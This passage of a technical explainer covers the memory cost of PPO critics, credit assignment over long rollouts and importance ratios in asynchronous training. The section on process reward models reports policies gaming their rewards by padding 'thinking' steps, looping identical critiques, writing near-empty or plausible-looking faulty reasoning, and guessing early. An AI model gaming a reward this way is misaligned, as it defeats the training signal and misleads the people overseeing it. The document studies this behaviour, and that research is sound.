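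Researchers in control can therefore choose the critic's size for its effect on learning. *Deconstructing Actor-Critic* (2026) compares critics with two layers of 64 units to critics with two layers of 256. The larger critics reduced the variation between runs at every learning rate and for every type of policy tested. With HalfCheetah's 17 inputs, the larger critic would have 13 times as many parameters but still need only 1.1 MB of memory. Enlarging a 7-billion-parameter critic by the same factor would give it 92 billion parameters, which would need almost 1.5 terabytes.

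### What the byte count leaves out

The 252 GB covers only weights, gradients and the optimizer's records. *ZeRO-Offload* (2021) calls these the model states and separately counts activations, temporary buffers and memory lost to fragmentation. *Activations* are the intermediate results of running a network forwards, which are needed again to compute gradients. The memory they take up grows with the number of tokens in the batch.

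Activations can take almost as much memory as the model states. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) estimates that PPO on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, with one 800-token sequence at a time on each GPU, needs 112 GB per GPU for model states and 101 GB for activations. The researchers scaled these figures up from a smaller model because the full version did not fit on their machine. Their eight GPUs split the optimizer's records among them, but each kept its own weights and gradients. For this setup, the byte accounting predicts 105 GB of model states per GPU, close to the estimate of 112 GB.

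Trainers can reduce activation memory by discarding most activations and recomputing them when needed, which takes extra time. They can also split long sequences across GPUs.

Only the policy uses some of the remaining memory. During generation, a model keeps an *attention cache* of intermediate results for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole prefix at each step. In the original Llama 7B, the cache takes up about 0.5 MB per token. A 10,000-token rollout therefore needs about 5 GB, and 64 such rollouts generated in parallel need about 335 GB, more than all the model states of PPO. Newer models have more compact caches, but reasoning models and agents also write longer rollouts. The critic needs no such cache because it doesn't generate text. As *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains, it predicts the values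 for all positions in a single forward pass over the finished sequence.

A large vocabulary also increases the policy's memory use more than the critic's. At every position, the policy's last layer outputs a score for every possible next token, while the critic outputs one number. With a vocabulary of 248,320 and 4 bytes per score, the policy's scores take about 1 MB per token, or 83 GB for a sequence of 84,000 tokens, before the trainer divides them among GPUs.

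Most large training systems keep separate copies of the policy for generating text. Each copy of a 7-billion-parameter model adds at least 14 GB. The critic therefore takes up a large share of the training memory but a smaller share of the whole system's memory, especially when rollouts are long.

### Taking turns on the same hardware

The critic and the policy do not have to be in GPU memory at the same time. *ZeRO-Offload* describes how to move model states into a computer's ordinary memory, which is slower than GPU memory but cheaper and more plentiful. It reports that a single GPU could then train a model ten times as large.

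*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to a much larger pair, a 122-billion-parameter model trained at Tencent to carry out long tasks on a Linux command line and a critic of the same size. The system uses 18 bytes per parameter, so each network needs about 2.2 terabytes. In every step, the critic trains first and the policy second, and each moves out of GPU memory while the other is working. The critic therefore needs no extra GPUs, but training takes longer.

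Even so, the main constraint was memory rather than computing speed. The first attempt to update both networks failed in the critic's forward pass, on a GPU that had already used over 95 percent of its memory. The model is a *mixture of experts*, in which each token passes through only 8 of 256 blocks in every layer. This saves computation but not memory, because the system must store all the blocks and their optimizer records. Yang and colleagues showed that rearranging the blocks could not reduce the total optimizer memory per GPU, so the only remedy was more GPUs.

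Their project shows that a well-equipped laboratory can train a full-size critic. *S3AC* (2026) describes work at a larger scale, pretraining critics for models with 35 and 397 billion parameters.

### Does the critic have to match the policy?

The 252 GB figure applies if the critic is as large as the policy. They are usually the same size because trainers can start both from the same pretrained model, but PPO doesn't require this. A critic has to judge how likely an attempt is to succeed, which may be easier than producing a successful attempt.

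Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, tested much smaller critics on mathematics problems, using Qwen3 models. An 8-billion-parameter policy improved on its starting point when trained with a 0.6-billion-parameter critic, but training with a full-size critic worked better. Adding a second small critic and averaging the two predictions brought little improvement, because the critics learned to make nearly the same predictions.

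In control, two critics start from different random weights and make different errors, so averaging their predictions cancels some of the errors. But two language-model critics start from the same pretrained weights and train on the same data, so their errors are more alike. To make the critics differ, Liu and colleagues trained each one on a different half of the responses to every prompt, then used the average of their predictions as the value for PPO.

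With this change, two critics of 1.7 billion parameters each could guide a policy with 14 billion. Peak memory was 20 percent lower than in PPO with a full-size critic, and each training step took about 20 seconds less. In the byte accounting, model states fall by 38 percent, from 448 GB to 278 GB. Peak memory probably fell by less because it also includes activations and other working memory, much of which the policy uses.

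A single critic with 1.7 billion parameters worked for the 8-billion-parameter policy but failed for the 14-billion-parameter one. A 4-billion-parameter critic worked for both. Larger critics also raised the policy's best score, and Liu and colleagues recommend the largest critic that fits in memory. Using more than two critics did not bring comparable gains.

These results show that small critics can work, but they do not isolate the effect of critic size. The full method also skips policy updates at the 20 percent of positions where the two critics agree most, and changes how training encourages varied output. Some of its advantage over ordinary PPO may come from these additions. The experiments used responses of at most about 8,000 tokens, much shorter than those of some reasoning models.

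*HiPER* (2026) reports a similar result for agents. On household tasks in a text simulator, averaged over three training runs, a policy with 7 billion parameters remained competitive when its critic had only 1.5 billion. A critic of that size needs 24 GB for its model states, compared with 112 GB for one as large as the policy.

In control, researchers have mostly shrunk the policy rather than the critic. Several studies that Liu and colleagues review found that the policy could be much smaller than the critic without losing performance. A robot's policy has to run quickly, sometimes on modest hardware, and it starts untrained, so it has no knowledge to lose by being smaller. A language model's policy is the model that the trainer wants to improve, so its size is fixed before reinforcement learning begins.

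### Sharing one network

A critic can also share most of its weights with the policy. The simplest way is to add a second output layer to the policy, one that gives a value instead of token scores. Training for both tasks then changes the same weights, so improving the value predictions can make the text worse.

Adapters reduce this conflict. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix, which is the product of two thin matrices. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries. At a rank of 128, the thin matrices have 4,096 × 128 entries each, or about 1 million in total. Only these entries, 6 percent as many as in the full matrix, need gradients and optimizer records.

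In 2023, Santacroce and colleagues introduced Hydra-PPO, which uses adapters to fit all four of PPO's networks into one. They first trained a model with two output layers, one for the next token and one for the reward, and then froze it. One set of adapters turned the frozen model into the policy, and another turned it into the critic. With the adapters switched off, the frozen model served as both the reference model and the reward model. At the proportions above, this kind of critic adds about 7 GB to a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 112 GB for a separate critic.

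They compared this with PPO that also used adapters but kept four separate copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Sharing reduced the memory for the models from 53 GB to 16 GB per GPU. They used the freed memory to process four sequences at a time instead of one, which cut the time per sample from 18.8 to 6.5 seconds. Nearly all of that gain came from faster generation.

Which version performed better depended on the size of the model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the shared version of Llama 7B had an expected win rate of 55.5 percent against all the other methods, compared with 50.7 percent for the version with separate copies. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the shared version had a lower rate than the separate one, 52.3 percent compared with 56.6 percent. Santacroce and colleagues suspect that the smaller model had too little capacity to combine the tasks.

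Giving the policy and the critic a single set of adapters worked worse at both sizes, with win rates of 46.5 and 47.5 percent, and saved less than 2 GB more. Sharing the adapters therefore caused most of the loss in performance but little of the memory saving, nearly all of which came from sharing the frozen weights.

Some trainers still share a network between the policy and the critic. *CLaaS* (2026) describes PPO on Qwen3-8B with rank-32 adapters and a critic that adds its own output layer to the policy's base model. Memory is a weak argument against critics in such a system, but the policy is then also limited to learning through its adapters.

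### What a critic costs in practice

In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much of PPO's resource use comes from training the critic. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with ordinary PPO, then froze the critic and continued to train the policy. In this second stage, the critic supplied both the baseline and the reward, replacing the answer checker, so they named the method Reward-Free Policy Optimization.

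Freezing the critic cut its memory from 16 bytes per parameter to 2. This reduced the model states of the two networks together by 44 percent, from 128 GB to 72 GB. The expected saving across eight GPUs was 7.0 GB on each, but the measured saving was 9.4 GB because the frozen critic also did not store activations for computing gradients. The table gives the median time for each part of a training step.

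| Part of the step | Critic trained | Critic frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Generating rollouts | 181 s | 176 s |
| Computing the old policy's probabilities | 43 s | 42 s |
| Predicting values | 38 s | 37 s |
| Updating the policy | 160 s | 156 s |
| Updating the critic | 151 s | – |
| Whole step, including minor tasks | 582 s | 421 s |

The step became 28 percent faster. Predicting values and updating the critic took up about a third of the original step, so a method without a critic would save roughly that much if everything else stayed the same. This estimate doesn't account for how useful the critic's predictions are. The proportion also depends on the length of the rollouts, and removing the critic's update makes less difference when generation takes up most of the step.

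A 300-step run used 281 GPU-hours with the frozen critic and 388 with a trained one, a saving of 107. Obtaining the frozen critic had taken 901 GPU-hours of PPO, plus 38 for checking progress, so it would take nine runs to recover that time. This calculation overstates the GPU-hours spent on the critic, because the same preparation also produced the policy from which all the later runs started.

The method depends on how well the frozen critic can tell right answers from wrong ones. It scored a random correct rollout higher than a random incorrect one 96 percent of the time. Part of this came from recognizing which problems were easy, and the figure fell to 84 percent when both rollouts were attempts at the same problem. Li and colleagues used 512 rollouts to set a score threshold for counting an answer as correct, and with that threshold the critic agreed with the checker on 93.4 percent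 of those same rollouts.

The critic's raw score was unsafe as a reward because it was higher for shorter answers, even among equally correct ones. In an earlier run that used the raw score, responses became 73 percent shorter within 100 steps and accuracy fell by 17 points. Li and colleagues therefore corrected the score for length and converted it to a reward of 0 or 1, so that raising a score further above the threshold would not increase the reward.

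With these corrections, the policy trained with the frozen critic averaged 41.1 percent on four test sets, compared with 41.8 percent for PPO with a checker and a trained critic. Both started from 40.0 percent, so they gained only 1.1 and 1.8 points. Because these gains are so small, the evidence for the savings in memory and time is stronger than the evidence that the policy learns equally well. The second stage of training used no answer labels, but in the first stage the critic learned from 563,200 rollouts that the checker had marked.

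### Fewer updates, seeds and tuning runs

Model size also limits how much researchers can learn about an algorithm. Two reinforcement learning runs with identical settings can produce very different results because of their random seeds, the numbers that determine the initial weights and sampled actions. In control, researchers therefore repeat each experiment with several seeds. *Deconstructing Actor-Critic* uses ten for each setting.

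Few researchers have the compute to repeat language model experiments with many seeds. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters. Early comparisons of design choices took 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours each. Later runs, which each removed one ingredient from their final recipe, ScaleRL, took 16,000, and the longest run took 100,000. Running a single 16,000-hour experiment with ten seeds would have used about 40 percent of the total budget. They write that the need for such large experiments "sidelines most of the academic community".

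Smaller studies face the same problem. Li and colleagues tested only one model size because each 300-step run occupied eight GPUs for 33 to 49 hours. They repeated their main experiment three times but ran the PPO comparison only once. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026), which compares PPO with GRPO, draws on more than 1,200 training runs, but only 96 involve language models. The rest are on control tasks, where repeating a run takes little compute.

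Language-model runs also contain fewer updates than classical control runs. In the original PPO experiments, one million actions in HalfCheetah gave about 156,000 gradient steps. The 100,000-hour run by Khatri and colleagues had 7,400 training steps. In the T1 project, where each step took about an hour, Yang and colleagues report about 110 steps for the main run. They used earlier trials on a 27-billion-parameter model to determine how much faster the critic should learn than the policy. A critic that needs hundreds of updates to become accurate would still be inaccurate at the end of a 110-step run, whereas in HalfCheetah those updates would be a small fraction of training.

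Tuning on short runs is cheaper but can mislead. Khatri and colleagues found that some methods that led at first fell behind when training continued. Their solution was to fit a curve to the early part of a run and predict the rest:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_C$ is the pass rate after computation $C$, $R_0$ is the starting pass rate and $A$ is the ceiling the method approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed for half of the total gain, and $B$ controls how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a method starts at 0.2 and has a ceiling of 0.6. It reaches 0.4 at $C_{\text{mid}}$, and with $B = 1$ it reaches 0.5 at three times that amount. A second method with a ceiling of 0.7 but a larger $C_{\text{mid}}$ could have a lower pass rate than the first in a short test and still surpass it with more computation.

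For the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the second 50,000. Fitting a curve makes each run more informative, but it cannot replace repeated runs, because a fit to one run does not show how much the result would change with another seed. The method also works only when training is stable, and some of the design choices that Khatri and colleagues tested became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours.

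A larger model does not always need more computation to reach a given result, however. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that the larger mixture-of-experts model in the ScaleRL study matched the 8-billion-parameter model with one-sixth of the reinforcement-learning computation. It still needed far more memory, because all of its experts had to be stored.

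## One reward for thousands of tokens

*Credit assignment* is the problem of determining how much each action contributed to a result. For a language model, the result usually comes once, after the last token. A checker that marks an answer right or wrong provides at most one bit of information, whether the answer has 50 tokens or 100,000. It provides a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1 percent, the average is 0.08 bits, because nearly every result is a failure and therefore easy to predict.

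Long tasks also have lower success rates. Suppose each step goes right 99 percent of the time and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is $0.99^{100}$, or 37 percent, over 100 steps, and about one in 23,000 over 1,000 steps. Success rates on real tasks are higher than this because models can notice and repair some of their mistakes. But if every step carries a fixed chance of an error that the model never repairs, the chance of success still falls exponentially with length.

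Most steps in a failed rollout are right. In the 100-step example, a failed rollout contains 1.6 wrong steps on average. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so it makes the right steps less likely along with the wrong ones. Successful rollouts make the right steps more likely again, and with enough data the net effect is correct, but longer tasks need more data.

HalfCheetah gives a reward at each of the 1,000 steps in a rollout. Bad torques slow the runner almost immediately, which lowers its reward, and a stumble at step 900 doesn't affect the rewards from the first 899 steps. Some classical tasks give rewards less often. A game of Go, for example, has one result after a few hundred moves. But reasoning models and agents can write tens of thousands of tokens before they receive their only reward.

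### How fast the signal fades

*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) calculates how length affects the gradient estimate in a simplified task. The task has $n$ *reasoning points*, intermediate results such as a lemma in a proof. Once a point's prerequisites are in place, the policy reaches it with probability $p$, and the final answer requires all $n$ points. The *signal-to-noise ratio* is the size of the average gradient estimate divided by the standard deviation of the estimate from a single rollout. If only the final answer earns a reward, this ratio shrinks in proportion to $p^{n/2}$.

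Rewards become rare as $n$ grows. A rollout succeeds with probability $q = p^n$, and a failed rollout contributes nothing to the gradient. The mean contribution per rollout is therefore proportional to $q$ and its standard deviation to $\sqrt{q}$, so their ratio is proportional to $\sqrt{q}$. This means the number of rollouts needed for a given precision grows as $1/q$. With $p = 0.9$, increasing $n$ from 10 points to 100 multiplies that number by about 13,000. A baseline hardly helps, because the average reward is close to zero when nearly every rollout fails.

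Partial credit changes how the ratio varies with $n$. The table shows this for a set of independent puzzles and for a chain of operations in which each step depends on the previous one.

| Reward | Independent puzzles | Chain of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | $p^{n/2}$ | $p^{n/2}$ |
| Share of points reached, with equal credit for every turn | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | $1/\sqrt{n}$ |
| Each point credited to the turn that reached it | $\sqrt{n}$ | Constant |

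Crediting turns separately makes longer sets of puzzles easier to learn from, since each puzzle provides its own evidence. Some of this gain comes from ignoring delayed effects, because the theorem credits a turn only for its own point and not for later points that depend on it. This is harmless when the puzzles are independent, but when later steps depend on earlier ones, it undervalues the early steps, much as a discount factor of 0 would.

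Fu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a simulated task in which an agent rewarded only at the goal needs more than 12 million attempts to succeed once. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time would succeed about as rarely on a task of about 1,600 steps.

### Progressive point matching

Their remedy, *progressive point matching*, requires a reference solution for every training problem. Before training, a language model reads the solution, lists its reasoning points, usually between 6 and 12, and notes which points depend on which. During training, the system cuts each rollout into segments, either one per turn or four chunks of equal length. Another language model, the judge, counts how many reference points the text has reached by the end of each segment. The reward for segment $k$ is the increase in that count:

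$$r_k = \phi_k - \phi_{k-1}$$

Reaching a point also counts as reaching every point it depends on, so a rollout that gets to the answer by a different route still receives full credit. Without this rule, a rollout that reached eight of the reference's ten points and then failed could earn more than one that solved the problem in an unexpected way.

The segment rewards add up to the number of points reached by the end, which is highest when the policy finds the answer. Fu and colleagues prove that the best policies under this reward are also the best under the final-answer reward, provided that some policy can solve the problem every time. Without that condition, training can favour a policy that never finds the answer over one that sometimes does. For example, if one policy always reaches nine points out of ten, and another finds the answer half the time, scoring ten, and otherwise reaches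 two points, their average scores are 9 and 6.

Classical control has a safer technique, *potential-based shaping*, which also rewards each increase in a progress score but subtracts the accumulated score at the end. The extra rewards therefore add up to the same total for every rollout from a given start, so they cannot change which policy is best. Two failed rollouts from the same start also end up with equal totals, however far each one got. Point matching lets failed rollouts keep their points, so training can favour a near miss over an attempt that made little progress.

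Fu and colleagues tested the method on GSM-Infinite, a generator of word problems in which $n$ sets the length of the reasoning. These are the success rates of a 1.7-billion-parameter model after training on 400 million tokens.

| Training reward | $n = 8$ | $n = 16$ | $n = 24$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Final answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Correctness of each segment | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
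| Point matching, equal credit for the whole rollout | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Point matching, credit by segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Credit by segment helped greatly on the longer problems but not on the shortest ones. The last three methods also included the final-answer reward. Removing that reward from point matching at $n = 24$ lowered success from 19.1 to 6.3 percent. Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation, as GRPO normally does, reduced success to 7.1 percent, so the gain depends heavily on details of the training method.

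Point matching's clearest advantage was on competition problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 16 attempts. GRPO could use only about 0.2 percent of rollouts and left pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts is correct, at the base model's 2.3 percent. Point matching could use about 95 percent of rollouts and raised pass@8 to 14.8 percent. The best alternative, which puts part of the solution in the prompt, reached 6.3 percent. With a broader set of training problems, point matching scored below GRPO on the AIME 2025 competition (53.5 versus 56.0 percent) and above it on HMMT 2025 (37.9 versus 35.4 percent).

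The judge can miscount. Rewording its instructions raised the rank correlation between its counts and the measured chance of success from 0.77 to 0.86. The policy can't copy the reference points because it never sees them, and repeating a point adds no reward. But it might still learn to assert likely intermediate results without deriving them. With a training limit of 8,192 tokens, the policy also learned to guess an answer early and stop, which point matching did not prevent.

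### Process reward models

A *process reward model* scores the correctness of each step and needs no reference solution when it does so. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a common form of the reward, in which $q$ is the model's estimate that step $z_t$ is correct, given the problem $x$ and the steps so far:

$$r_t = \log q(z_t \text{ is correct} \mid x, z_{1:t})$$

A step with an estimate of 90 percent gets a penalty of 0.1, and one with an estimate of 10 percent gets 2.3, so the main penalty falls where the argument seems to go wrong. Every step adds some penalty, however, which favours short solutions. Ten steps at 95 percent add up to a penalty of 0.5, and twenty add up to 1.0. The textbook also warns that human labels for steps are expensive and that a policy may learn to write steps that merely look plausible.

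Other versions give each step a positive score and add the scores up, which rewards padding. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a model that produced more and more "thinking" steps, which scored well, and fewer steps that tried to solve the problem. The paper instead defines the value of a state as the lowest of the remaining step rewards. Suppose a solution has scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Two filler steps at 0.9 raise the sum from 2.0 to 3.8 but leave the minimum at 0.2. The survey by Yang and colleagues reports that this change substantially reduces gaming. It does not remove every loophole. In another version of the training, the baseline penalized responses with more steps, and the model eventually wrote its whole answer as a single step.

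Taking the minimum also cannot help if the scores are wrong. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME problems with a process reward model as the only source of reward. The policy's scores rose above 0.9 while its accuracy stayed below 4 percent. Tiwari and colleagues attribute about 43 percent of the increase in reward to style.

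How the policies gamed the reward depended on the scoring rule. Skywork's reward model estimates the chance of success after each step, and the researchers used the estimate after the last step. Policies trained on it wrote elaborate but faulty reasoning. With Qwen's reward model, the researchers used the lowest step score, and the policies wrote very little, since a nearly empty text contains almost no errors. Qwen's model also gave high scores to many solutions that the researchers had paired with an unrelated question. This was a severe test, with hard problems, a small policy and no answer checker.

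A checker can limit how much a policy exploits its rewards, but intermediate rewards still need safeguards. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a reward for a single calculus problem. The correct answer, 117, earns 1, a known near miss of 118 earns 0.6, and any other answer earns credit for its steps. Because policies often repeat early steps to collect partial credit, a response that loops without reaching the answer loses 0.3. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports similar behaviour in a model that earned process rewards for critiques resembling human ones. Late in training, the model repeated identical critiques, so its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

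Even accurate step scores can mislead, because a step can be correct but useless. This may explain why, on GSM-Infinite, rewarding correct segments did worse than rewarding only the final answer.

In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) see a related danger in researchers' use of step-level signals to both train and evaluate agents. If the training and evaluation signals rest on the same mistaken idea of progress, the evaluation will miss the faults that training encouraged.

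### Dividing up a real outcome

Three methods for agents keep the original reward and change only how much each turn contributes to the update, so a policy cannot earn extra reward by impressing a judge. These methods can still credit the wrong turns. They also have no reward to divide among turns when every rollout for a prompt fails, which is when point matching helps most.

**Hindsight.** Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the fact that good actions look more likely once we know that the attempt succeeded. For a pass-or-fail reward, Bayes' rule makes this exact:

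$$\frac{P(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)} = \frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

If an action raises the chance of success from 40 to 70 percent, the ratio is 1.75. This ratio also equals the action's probability given success divided by its original probability. HCAPO estimates the probability given success by adding the successful outcome to the prompt and measuring the probability the policy then assigns to its own actions. This takes one forward pass and about 8.3 percent of training time. HCAPO then multiplies the reward by the ratio, normalizes the product, and adds it to GRPO's advantage.

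HCAPO's estimate departs from Bayes' rule by dividing by the average score of the actions in the same rollout, rather than by the action's original probability. Suppose an agent faces a closed door and has only one sensible action. That action is almost certain with or without hindsight, so its true ratio is about 1, but HCAPO may score it well above the rollout's average and give it extra credit. A policy could also raise its scores by writing more predictable text, though only in successful rollouts. In failed rollouts with a reward of 0, multiplying by the reward gives 0 for every action, so the hindsight scores can't be used to locate the mistake. Tan and colleagues add that small models may score their own actions less precisely.

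**Mixed episode and step credit.** An earlier method, Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO), finds places where different rollouts of a task met the same observation, such as the same web page, and compares how well they did from there. It adds this step-level advantage to the advantage of the whole episode in a fixed proportion. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces GACA, which varies the proportion from step to step:

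$$A_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,A^{\text{episode}} + \lambda_t\,A^{\text{step}}_t, \qquad \lambda_t = \min(0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\ 1)$$

Here $c_t$ is the average negative log-probability of the tokens at step $t$, divided by its average over the rollout, so it measures how surprising the response was. Suppose a rollout succeeded and has an episode advantage of 1, but other rollouts did better from the same page, so the step advantage is −0.5. If the response was as surprising as average, $\lambda_t$ is 0.75 and the mixture is −0.125. If it was 0.4 times as surprising as average, $\lambda_t$ is 0.6 and the mixture is +0.1.

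The reasoning is that surprising responses tend to come at real decisions. To check this, the researchers sampled 32 new responses at each of 64 points in finished rollouts. At the more surprising points, two responses led to different actions 17.9 percent of the time, compared with 10.4 percent at the less surprising ones. The signal can still be wrong, because unusual wording also counts as surprise and two agents on the same page may have done different things beforehand. Gaming the signal would gain little, since surprise only shifts weight between two comparisons of real outcomes.

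The next table gives success rates for a 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a text simulator of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 90.8% | 72.8% or 75.2% |
| HCAPO | 91.4% | 73.8% |
| GACA | 98.2% | 83.6% |

HCAPO matches GiGPO, whose WebShop result differs between the two papers that quote it. GACA's lead is harder to interpret because the GACA paper copied the rival results from other papers and reported the training checkpoint that did best in validation. The ALFWorld error bars come from repeated evaluations of a single trained model.

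The GACA paper's own comparisons with a 1.5-billion-parameter model are fairer. GACA reached a 96.9 percent success rate on ALFWorld, compared with 93.1 percent for the best fixed mixture. Shuffling the surprise scores among the steps of each rollout reduced success to 88.5 percent, which suggests that it matters which step gets which score. The extra calculation takes 0.09 seconds of a training step that lasts about 372 seconds.

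**The model's own summaries.** Long searches can produce more text than a model can usefully process, so agents periodically replace the earlier history with a summary they write. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has the model cite the turns that supplied critical evidence, and treats each citation as a claim that the turn deserves credit.

A model could cite every turn, so the method checks citations against other rollouts of the same question. It matches searches that returned largely the same documents. If at least two successful rollouts and no failed ones cite a turn, its positive advantage gets the largest boost. If both successful and failed rollouts cite it, the boost disappears. If at least two failed rollouts and no successful ones cite it, its negative advantage becomes more negative.

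On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require many searches, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 40.6 percent, compared with 27.7 percent for GRPO and 32.1 percent for the best competing method. With 32 billion parameters, the figures were 47.0, 33.3 and 41.4 percent. These are averages over three runs, but the test set has only 83 questions, so the lead over the best competing method is about seven questions for the smaller model and five for the larger.

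Citations helped little without the comparison between rollouts. The smaller model scored 28.9 percent with citations alone, compared with 32.5 percent when it used random citations and the comparison. When the researchers removed only the penalty for repeated failures, the model learned to search too much without settling on an answer, and scored 26.5 percent. The comparison can also be wrong, because a harmless search may appear in two failed rollouts by chance.

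GiGPO did slightly worse than GRPO on this test with the smaller model, despite its large lead on ALFWorld. ALFWorld's simulated houses present the same observations repeatedly, while open-ended searches probably produce fewer exact matches. Like GiGPO, GACA relies on these matches, so its results may not carry over to open-ended search.

### Waiting for the slowest rollout

Differences in length also create a scheduling problem. HalfCheetah rollouts are all equally long, so parallel copies finish together. Suppose a language model generates 16 rollouts in parallel, 15 with 5,000 tokens and one with 100,000. If training waits for all of them and they all generate tokens at the same speed, the hardware reserved for them is busy only 11 percent of the time. GRPO has to wait because it uses the average reward of the whole group to calculate each advantage.

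*Asynchronous* training avoids the idle time by updating the policy while generation continues. In *SPO++*, Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026) replace the group average with a running record of how often the model has solved each prompt, so the model can learn from a single finished rollout. Their system trains on whichever rollouts finish first, which they note can favour shorter ones.

Unequal rollout lengths can also unbalance the update. Suppose a successful rollout has 100 tokens and an advantage of 1, and a failed one has 900 tokens and an advantage of −1. The advantage averages zero over the two rollouts but −0.8 over their 1,000 tokens, so the update mostly pushes probabilities down. Ruan and colleagues therefore centre and scale the advantages over tokens. In a short test on ALFWorld with three seeds, this raised their measure of learning by 10.7 points compared with centring over rollouts.

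The drawback of asynchronous training is stale data. At 50 tokens per second, a rollout of 100,000 tokens takes 33 minutes. If the trainer updates the policy every 100 seconds, the policy will have changed 20 times before the rollout ends.

### Importance ratios over long sequences

Trainers correct for stale data with *importance ratios*, the same ratios of new to old probability that PPO uses. Suppose the old policy chose a token 50 percent of the time and the new policy would choose it 60 percent of the time. The token appears in the old data less often than the new policy would produce it, so each appearance should count $0.6/0.5 = 1.2$ times. Each appearance of an alternative should count $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$ times.

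The exact correction for a whole rollout of $T$ tokens is the product of all its ratios,

$$W = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \rho_t$$

The average of $W$ over rollouts from the old policy is exactly 1 at any length, but its spread grows exponentially with length. If the ratios are independent with mean 1 and variance $v$, the average of $W^2$ is $(1+v)^T$. It takes roughly that many old rollouts to provide as much information as one fresh rollout.

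| Typical deviation of each ratio from 1 | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.1 | 2.7 | 22,000 |
| 3.2 percent | 2.7 | 22,000 | about $10^{43}$ |

With a deviation of 3.2 percent and 10,000 tokens, a typical rollout has a weight of about 0.007. The average weight is still 1 because a very few rollouts have enormous weights, and those few would determine the whole update.

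These deviations come from both stale data and numerical differences between the generating and training programs. Suppose the generator gave a token a probability of 0.010, the trainer computes 0.012 for the same policy, and the updated policy gives 0.015. The numerical mismatch contributes a factor of 1.2 and the update a factor of 1.25, for a total ratio of 1.5. A random mismatch of 1 percent per token is enough to make the product of the ratios useless at 100,000 tokens, even if none of the data is stale.

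Trainers therefore give up the exact correction. PPO's ratio for a single token accounts for the changed chance of choosing that token, but not for the changed chance of reaching its prefix. Ruan and colleagues also cap ratios at 2, so a token whose probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.05 is weighted by 2 instead of 5. Fu and colleagues drop tokens whose probabilities differ by a factor of two or more between the generating and training programs. These measures reduce noise but add some bias, which grows as the data gets older, so asynchronous systems commonly limit how many updates a rollout may lag behind the current policy.

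## Why learned critics fail on long text, and what repairs them

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) used ordinary PPO to train a model on mathematics problems that need long reasoning. The model's accuracy fell from the start, and its answers became much shorter. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, they traced the failure to the critic, even though a critic should be most useful on long text, where it is hardest to tell which tokens earned the reward. After two changes to how the critic learns, PPO's score on AIME problems rose from 5.6 to 49.0.

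### What a critic has to predict

When the reward is 1 or 0, the critic has to predict, at every prefix, the chance that the current policy will finish correctly. This chance depends on how hard the problem is, whether the reasoning so far is sound, and how capable the policy is, so the right prediction changes as training improves the policy.

In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) show how much the accuracy of value predictions depends on knowing the policy. They asked GPT-5 to predict how often an 8-billion-parameter model would succeed when continuing from partly finished solutions. GPT-5's mean squared error was 0.164, or 0.129 when the prompt gave the model's size and average success rate. A critic that started from the 8-billion-parameter model and trained on the outcomes of that model's attempts had an error of 0.051.

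Values also change more abruptly in text than in most control tasks. A small change in HalfCheetah's posture usually has little effect on its expected return, but one dropped minus sign can ruin a nearly finished derivation.

### Generalized advantage estimation

PPO turns the critic's predictions into advantages by *generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), which dates from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015). It starts from the change in the critic's prediction across one action, plus any reward for that action, and adds up these changes with shrinking weights:

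$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

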